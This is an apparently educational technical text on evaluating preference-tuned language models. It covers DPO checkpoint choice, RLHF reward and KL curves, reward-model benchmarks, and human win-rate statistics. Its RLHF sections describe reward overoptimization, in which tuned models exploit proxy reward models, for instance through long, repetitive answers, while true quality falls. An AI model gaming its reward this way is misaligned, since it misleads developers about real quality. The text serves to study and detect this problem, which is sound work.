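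When a task has a clear measure of success, that measure can replace the judge. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) saves a DPO checkpoint every 50 steps and picks the one with the highest accuracy on development tasks. Its evidence against choosing checkpoints by loss comes from the SFT stage, where two of three models reached their highest accuracy well after their lowest validation loss.

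The number of prompts limits how small a difference between checkpoints a developer can detect. With 256 prompts, a three-point difference in win rate could easily be chance. Estimating a single win rate to within two points takes about 2,400 prompts. Luck also affects which checkpoint scores highest, as Chang and colleagues found with SFT checkpoints, so the final win rate should come from prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

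Comparing generated answers takes more work than computing a loss, but a bad choice of settings can make the model worse. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mahadik and colleagues estimate that the best setting would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. They found that chat scores gave useful rankings of the settings after 20% to 30% of training, so a developer can drop the weakest settings early and use the remaining budget to evaluate more checkpoints from the others.

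The loss still helps catch failed runs. If it stays near 0.693, the model has probably learned little from the pairs. A steep fall in the log-probability of the preferred answers is harder to interpret. The quickest check is to read a few dozen of the model's new answers to see what it now writes instead.

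## Reward scores and distance from the starting model in RLHF

During RLHF, the reward model's score gives developers a continuous measure of the language model's own answers, which the SFT and DPO losses don't provide. But because training directly optimizes this score, developers need other measures to tell real improvement from overoptimization.

### Four curves from one run

A typical PPO run produces curves for the policy loss, the average reward, the KL divergence from the reference model and the average answer length.

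The policy loss shows the least about quality. Leaving aside a limit that PPO places on the size of each update, the loss for an answer is

L = −(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) · A

where π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the answer. A is the advantage, the difference between the answer's reward and the expected reward. Suppose the model writes two answers to the career prompt, with rewards of 2 and 0, and the expected reward is their average, 1. The advantages are +1 and −1. At the start of an update both probability ratios equal 1, so the average loss is zero. Much later in training, the model writes two answers with rewards of 6 and 4. The expected reward is now 5, the advantages are again +1 and −1, and the average loss is again zero, although the average reward has risen by 4.

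Unlike an SFT validation loss, which is measured on fixed example answers, the policy loss in RLHF is not comparable over time, because the answers and the expected reward both change with the model. A sudden spike in the policy loss can still be a sign of unstable training.

A flat reward curve suggests that training is not working. A rising curve shows that the model has learned to score well with this particular reward model, but PPO trained it to do that, so the curve is not independent evidence of quality. Some logs also show the reward after the KL penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract the penalty from each answer's reward. If the average score is 3, the KL is 20 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 2 and the penalised reward is 1. A developer who sees only the combined curve can't tell a falling score from a growing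 penalty.

Developers have to estimate the KL from samples. The simplest estimate averages the log-ratio over the model's answers, but with few samples it can be negative, which a true KL never is. For example, log-ratios of −1 and 0.5 average −0.25. Coste and colleagues instead average half the square of the log-ratio, which gives 0.31 for the same two values. This estimate is steadier but accurate only while the two models are close. KL values from runs that use different estimates are not directly comparable.

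Answer length is the easiest curve to check by reading the answers. When Coste and colleagues trained a model for too long against a single reward model, its answers became long and repetitive. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeatedly called it a major hub for airlines. But longer answers are not always worse. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, one assistant gained votes with much longer answers.

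### Scoring the answers with a gold model

The direct way to detect overoptimization is to have people judge the model's answers at many points in training. Because that is expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to raise a proxy's score, and used the gold model only to measure the results.

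The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In their runs without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew at a roughly constant rate. The gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The table shows the curve for a = 1 and b = 0.4.

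| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b · ln d, is zero. This happens at d = e^((a − b)/b) = e^1.5, or about 4.5. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b) = e^2.5, or about 12.2. Beyond that point the model is worse than before RLHF, even though its proxy score is at its highest.

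The formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives, not because a theory predicted it. But Rafailov and colleagues found that it also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL.

### Why the gold score falls

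Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, the gold score and the noise each follow a bell curve, and the noise has half the variance of the gold score. Answers chosen for their high proxy scores then tend to be ones whose scores the noise raised. Each extra point of proxy score comes with an average of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of a point of gold score. This explains why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, but not why it later falls, since under these assumptions it would keep rising.

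Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Training then eventually makes answers longer than is helpful. They interpret the coefficient a as reflecting the loss to noise and b as reflecting these failures on unfamiliar answers.

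Larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a. A modest reduction in b moves the peak a long way. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09 and the KL at the peak from 20 to 106. A KL limit that worked well with one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another. To find the right limit from the formula, a developer needs gold scores or human judgements from several points in a run.

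The size of the tuned model seems to matter less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from RLHF than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it scored higher before tuning, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not change the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty could prevent overoptimization of a single reward model trained on noisy labels, but only at a strength that significantly reduced the final gold score.

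Their alternative was to train five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and to use either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both versions prevented overoptimization with a KL penalty one twentieth as strong. Researchers can also track the variance among the five scores during training. When training used the plain average, this variance grew substantially, which suggests that the tuned model had moved towards answers the reward models could not score reliably. But errors that all five models share would not show up in the variance.

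### The reward model's own loss and data

Ideally, a developer would know how well a reward model will withstand RLHF before starting it. The model's validation loss, which measures how well it predicts the labels of held-out pairs, might indicate this. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this.

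A year later, Coste and colleagues got a less encouraging result with five reward models of 44 million parameters each. Optimizing against the model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against some with lower losses did. The two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues' reward models differed greatly in size and amount of data, so their losses varied widely, whereas models that differ only in their random seeds have nearly equal losses. Validation loss may therefore identify a poor reward model without helping to choose among similar ones. The 44-million-parameter models are also tiny by current standards, and benchmarks designed for reward models offer a broader test than a single loss.

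Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory assumes that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, they prove that

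gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of two limits, one from the KL budget and one from the data, determines the result. Picking the best of n random answers moves the model by a KL of slightly less than ln n, and the best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s is about s · √(2 · ln n) above the average. A KL budget of K therefore allows a gain of about s · √(2K). The data impose a separate limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about the rest.

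In the most generous case, p = 1, every compared answer could suit every prompt. With 600 comparisons, the data limit is then 3.8 standard deviations, and a KL above about 7 cannot raise it. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 5.2 standard deviations, reached at a KL of about 13. So 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula gives the best possible result for a given amount of data, and an actual run can do much worse, so the formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curve falls.

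To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, chose the answer with the highest proxy score, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained only 57%. The evidence for the square root over ln M was stronger with the two larger proxies.

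The slow growth with data is therefore better established than its exact form. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model and did not train one with PPO. No people judged the answers.

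### Comparing methods at the same distance

A method can look better on final scores alone just because it ran for longer. Researchers therefore plot each method's reward against its KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the model has moved during training. The highest reward a method reaches at each KL divergence is called its reward-KL frontier. The film-review test in the original DPO paper compared methods this way.

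Suppose method A raises the reward score by 1.5 at a KL divergence of 10 from the starting model, and method B raises it by 1.8 at a KL of 60. B has the higher final score, but the comparison is unfair if A would have gained 2.2 at a KL of 60. If A's curve of reward against KL lies above B's at every distance, A gains more reward for the same change to the model. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how far the developer is willing to move the model.

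The comparison breaks down when methods use KL in different ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without any change to the model's weights. Its KL is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of only 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. PPO runs can go far beyond that, and Coste and colleagues cut off their plots at 150. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. They conclude that KL is a sound measure of progress within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change in style that affects neither reward can raise the KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

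The same problem limits the use of the 2026 formula. PPO may need a much higher KL than an ideal method to achieve the same gain, so a KL ceiling of 13 for an ideal method is not a stopping point for PPO.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, PPO and best-of-n looked more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

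### Gold models are models too

A gold model reveals overoptimization because its errors differ from the proxy's. If both models overrate confident or lengthy answers, both scores will rise while people grow less satisfied. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic setting might not match reality. Their setup also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they want, since a gold model's label is correct by definition.

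Gold scores can also conflict with other substitutes for human judgement. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of removing or relabelling doubtful preference pairs before DPO. On the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4o judged the models trained on cleaned data at least as good as the model trained on uncleaned data on 58% to 69% of prompts. But a reward model not used in the cleaning gave 10 of the 13 a lower average score than it gave the model trained on uncleaned data. The GPT-4o percentages count ties as successes, which may explain part of the conflict, because a model can then score above 50% while losing more often than it wins.

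Even with a perfect reward model, average reward and win rate can also rank two models differently. Suppose every answer from the comparison model has a reward of 0. Model A's answers have a reward of 3 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and model B's always have a reward of 0.8. Model A has the higher average reward, 1 versus 0.8, but it beats the comparison model on only half the prompts, while model B beats it on all of them.

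| | Average reward | Win rate under the Bradley-Terry formula |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 61% |
| Model B | 0.8 | 69% |

One model can have a higher average reward than another even if people would choose the other model's answers more often, because a large lead on one prompt adds a lot to the average but counts as at most one win. Zhang and Ranganath show that average reward is equivalent to a transformed win rate if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If preferences do not follow it, average reward may not match any win rate.

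### Where training loss did follow win rate

Zhang and Ranganath also tested methods whose objective is a form of win rate over the starting model, minus a KL penalty. RLHF is one of these methods when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the penalty, the loss is the objective with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means a higher win rate of that form, as long as the estimated preferences are correct. PPO's loss for a single batch is different because it compares each answer with the model's current average.

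They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, varying β, the form of win rate and the model that estimated preferences, for a total of 72 settings. Lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate on test prompts (rank correlation, p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but a p-value does not measure how strong a relationship is. If the test used one result per setting, this p-value implies a moderate correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.45. Neither β nor the choice of preference model was clearly related to the win rate.

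The experiment left less room for overoptimization than ordinary RLHF does, because the same judge model labelled the training data and scored the final answers. A third of the settings also used that judge directly in training. In 19 of the 72 settings, the tuned model had a win rate below 50%, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between failed and successful runs.

Some of those failures occurred even without a flawed reward model. On HH-RLHF with β at 0.1, RLHF with a learned reward model reached a win rate of 69%. Replacing the learned model with the judge, which was correct by definition, gave only 50%. Zhang and Ranganath attribute such results to the difficulty of optimization. A disappointing win rate after RLHF therefore has at least two possible causes, which the reward curve helps to distinguish. If the reward has barely risen, the optimizer has probably failed.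 If the reward has risen steadily while the win rate fell, overoptimization is more likely.

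## Whether testing the reward model predicts the tuned model

An RLHF run takes far more computing time than scoring a few thousand stored answers, so developers often choose a reward model by its reward accuracy on held-out comparisons, expecting the most accurate one to produce the best tuned model. Choosing by accuracy works well when the reward model only selects among finished answers. When its scores are used to train another model, accuracy is much less informative and mostly helps to rule out bad reward models.

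### How the benchmarks build their items

The original RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. Strong reward models now typically score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives most prompts one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model has to score the right answer above all three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of these items right. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

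The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the final score is the plain average of the six.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error, sometimes inserted on purpose | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then by hand |
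| Math | 183 | An incorrect result | Majority vote among answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request that it should decline | GPT-4o with rubrics, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to a slightly altered prompt | They checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is not among several correct answers | By hand |

About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues confirmed that none of the prompts overlap with any of 20 common benchmarks. If they did overlap, a reward model's score might match a tuned model's results only because both tests used the same questions.

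Ties contains prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 1 and "brown" 0. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. Training on these scores would mostly teach a model to say "red", so the Ties score also depends on the size of these gaps.

Most of the items test whether a reward model detects errors. Malik and colleagues chose this approach because people's preferences are subjective, but a high score is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model would rank, say, career advice the way readers would.

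LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which covers both errors and taste. One part consists of 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In these comparisons, 6,120 people judged answers from 20 models. The other part has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and IFEval, each with 32 sampled answers that programs can check for correctness.

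Agreement with the voters is low. On hard prompts, the best dedicated reward model chose the same answer as the voter 66.6% of the time. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just picks the longer answer, matched the voter 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model (59.3%).

### Selecting answers and training on scores

In best-of-N sampling, the reward model only has to pick one of N finished answers. For the career prompt, a language model might write 16 lists of ideas and show the user the highest-scoring one, so each reply requires generating about 16 times as much text.

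Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. An SFT version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' average results across the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The factuality items were the best predictor overall, and the math items predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. However, six of the seven benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Only AlpacaEval 2 measures preference, with a language model as the judge.

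The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO, and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. The model scored 54.1 before PPO, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores produced weaker models. But suitable reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models that performed about as well as the DPO version.

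Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to lineage, the model from which a reward model was trained. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu model, even though Llama Instruct and Tülu share a Llama base model. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from their own model, instead of downloading the top reward model.

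Best-of-N is easier to predict because the model that writes the answers stays the same and only the ranking of its answers matters. In PPO, the size of the score differences matters too, and the answers change in response to the reward model's mistakes.

### Human votes on nine tuned models

None of these PPO results involved human votes, but LMArena collected some to check PPE. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine reward models selected the answers it scored highest, and DPO trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of selections. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine tuned models and three untuned ones. The table shows the results next to each reward model's accuracy on hard prompts.

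| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

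Each Arena score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The best tuned model scored 44 points above the worst, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two. Four reward models produced no measurable improvement over the starting model.

These figures give a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and Arena score, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. LMArena reports a peak correlation of 0.80, based largely on each reward model's weakest prompt categories. The researchers suggest that training can exploit any weakness, so a reward model's worst category may matter more than its average. This is plausible, but they compared many metrics and ways of combining categories on only nine reward models, so the highest correlation is probably due in part to chance.

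LMArena also found that how well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no relation to how useful it was for training. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the chatbots nearly as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts, yet it had the lowest accuracy in the table. DPO learns from single answers, and a reward model's errors on those can cancel out when its scores are averaged for each chatbot.

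The experiment used one round of DPO on answers from the starting model, so the reward model never scored the tuned models' own answers. This gave the tuned models less opportunity to exploit the reward model than RLHF would.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied RLHF with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three sets of comparisons. The researchers used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same prompts and settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the tuned model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B, the tuned model's performance collapsed.

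| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (human preferences) | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with wrong reasons, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

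According to Lai and colleagues, testing a reward model can fail to predict how the tuned model behaves because the reward model may pick the right reply for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model has to choose between a kind reply with bullet points and a cold one without. If it picks the kind reply because of the bullet points, its choice is still correct, but a model trained on its scores could learn to add bullet points instead of being kind.

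They propose a stricter measure, the share of all comparisons in which a reward model makes the right choice for the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, this share is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the reward models they tested, the stricter measure's correlation with the tuned models' benchmark averages was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

The contrast depends largely on the collapsed run. Lai and colleagues publish benchmark averages for six other runs, and the gap is much smaller among those. The correlation rises to between 0.65 and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and is between 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter measure. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them, so the stricter measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. Even so, the experiment shows that two reward models with equal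 accuracy can have very different effects.

### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four reward models of different sizes. They built them by training Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on Nvidia's preference data. The reward models scored 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2%, respectively, on the original RewardBench. The researchers then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

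Tuning with the largest reward model gave the best results on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard after adjusting for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy in competition mathematics than tuning with the smallest one, while programming scores hardly differed. The model tuned with the smallest reward model gained reward mainly by writing longer answers, and much of its improvement on Arena-Hard disappeared after the style adjustment.

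In this comparison, RewardBench correctly identified the best reward model. But Wang and colleagues warn from experience that the highest-scoring reward model does not always produce the best tuned model, though low-scoring ones usually produce poor ones. They suggest that differences between scores above 90% may matter less than how easily a model can exploit the reward model. The training recipe may also have favoured the larger reward models, because it had no KL penalty and the researchers found that smaller reward models needed one to keep training stable.

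A high score also gives no information about skills the benchmark leaves out. RLHF with the 72-billion-parameter reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score by 20 points but lowered its IFEval score by 21. RewardBench has categories for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, but none for following precise instructions.

### The spread of the rewards

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a reward from the mean, over answers that the model in training would write:

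Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²]

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, and developers can choose between a "flat" reward model and a "steep" one.

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True reward | Flat reward model | Steep reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 25% | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| D | Almost never | −1 | −1 | −1 |

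The flat reward model ranks all six pairs correctly. The steep one wrongly ranks C above B, so its accuracy is 83%. Both give the language model's current answers an average reward of 0, but the variance of those rewards is 0.005 for the flat one and 0.375 for the steep one.

In the simplest version of methods such as PPO, the change in an answer's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to its probability times its advantage:

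π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])

One update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of A from 25% to 25.6% under the flat reward model and to 33.4% under the steep one. The average true reward rises by 0.009 with the flat model and by 0.079 with the steep one, so the increase is more than eight times as large with the less accurate reward model.

Multiplying all the flat model's rewards by ten would speed up training. Razin and colleagues remove such differences of scale by normalizing the rewards before comparing variances. Normalizing does not help if a reward model uses most of its range to separate ordinary answers from ones like D, which the model being trained never writes.

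"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's responses before tuning. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. That proof assumes a tabular model, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model with high variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

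High variance is harmful when a reward model gives its highest scores to bad answers, because training then quickly makes the model worse. Variance also depends on the model being trained. If a different model wrote D half the time and the other answers in the same proportions as before, the flat reward model's variance would be about 0.25 instead of 0.005. A single benchmark score therefore can't show how well a reward model will train every model. The dependence of variance on the model being trained may also contribute to the lineage effect, although Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation.

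### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some wrong rankings barely affect training and others speed it up. An error does little harm if the model almost never writes the misranked answer. It is also usually harmless if the overrated answer still scores below the average for the model's answers, because training will generally make that answer less likely.

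A reward model's error can help when it keeps the tuned model from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit grows in proportion to 0.20 · 1.42 = 0.284, and the best answer's to 0.01 · 1.62 = 0.016. The mediocre answer's logit therefore grows about 17 times as fast, and the model may stay stuck on that answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit grows.

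Shang and colleagues turned part of this theory into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest reward of any rejected answer < max(reward of the preferred answer, average reward of the model's own answers)

Suppose the model's own answers have an average reward of 0.5. If a reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts this as an error but harm-aware accuracy does not. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.9 instead, both measures count an error.

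The researchers trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models, and ran each combination three times. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers instead.

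But the rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the prompts used in training. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward for any measure based on them to work reliably.

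### What a reward-model score supports

If one developer's reward model scores 67% on RewardBench 2 and another's scores 55%, the first developer can reasonably expect better selections from best-of-N, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark. But the difference gives little reason to expect a better tuned model from RLHF, because PPO results were about the same across that range. A score well below 50% would be a reason to look for another reward model.

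A reward model's benchmark score also can't show whether a particular RLHF run succeeded, because every checkpoint in the run shares the same reward model, including any from after overoptimization set in. A developer can use the benchmark to discard the weakest candidate reward models, then measure the accuracy and variance of the rest on answers from the model they plan to train. Short trial runs with the best two or three would then show which one improves the model's answers, provided the reward model isn't used to judge them.

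## Human comparisons and win rates

Zhang and Ranganath's proof, mentioned in the first section, identifies win rate as the one way to evaluate a model from preference data alone. When people do the judging, the win rate still depends on choices the proof leaves to the evaluator, and on voters who can be wrong or disagree.

### Why the measure has to be a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath consider every way of turning a model, a set of prompts, a comparison model and people's preferences into a single score, and then impose two conditions.

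One requirement covers the simplest case, in which there is a single prompt and each model has its own fixed answer. The score must then rise with the share of people who prefer the model's answer. Otherwise a model could score well by giving the answer that people like less.

The other condition is that if a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of A's score plus 30% of B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparison answers. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy break this rule because they give a stored pair the same weight whether or not the model would ever write those answers.

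The proof builds the general formula out of simple cases. Suppose the only prompt is the career prompt and the comparison model always gives the same answer. Of the people asked, 80% prefer five concrete steps to that answer, and 40% prefer "stay positive" to it. By the first condition, the two answers score h(0.8) and h(0.4), where h is some increasing function. By the second, a model that gives the concrete steps 70% of the time and "stay positive" otherwise scores

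0.7 · h(0.8) + 0.3 · h(0.4)

If h leaves its input unchanged, this is 0.68, the ordinary win rate. Any set of prompts and answers is a mixture of such simple cases, so the only formula that meets both conditions is

score = E[h(P(y preferred to y_0 | x))]

which is the win-rate formula from the first section with h applied to each preference.

The evaluator still has to choose h. Average reward corresponds to one choice and the ordinary win rate to another, and the two measures ranked models A and B in opposite orders in the RLHF section. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the best possible model is the same for every h and every comparison model, because it writes only the highest-reward answers. Real models fall short of this ideal, and their order can depend on the comparison. The table shows this for A, which has a reward of 3 on half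 the prompts and −1 on the rest, and B, which has a reward of 0.8 on every prompt.

| Reward of the comparison model's answers | Win rate of model A | Win rate of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 69% |
| 3 | 26% | 10% |

Model B looks better than model A against the weak comparison model, but worse against the strong one. The choice of prompts or voters can also reverse a ranking. A win rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the prompts, the comparison model and who voted.

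The proof also takes preference data as the only evidence, and these data don't include how much better one answer is than another. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows the problems this can cause. The table is a simplified version of the paper's example, with invented values for how useful each style of answer is.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
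|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Style B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Style A has a win rate of 67% because people choose it on two of the three prompts, but style B is more useful overall. Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only preferences, there is some goal on which the tuned model falls far short of the best achievable one. It falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose from. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show how often real tasks come close to it.

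### From votes to a win rate

To measure a win rate, the evaluator collects prompts that were not used in tuning and has both models answer each one. A voter sees the two answers without the models' names and in random order, so that a habit of picking the first answer favours neither model. The voter picks one or declares a tie, which usually counts as half a win.

Suppose the tuned model wins on 275 of 500 prompts and loses on 225. Its win rate p is 55%, and the usual 95% interval for n independent votes is

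p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.55 ± 1.96 · √(0.55 · 0.45/500) = 0.55 ± 0.044

or about 50.6% to 59.4%. The vote barely rules out that the two models are equally good, and it can't distinguish a trivial lead from a substantial one. Halving the width of the interval would take 2,000 prompts.

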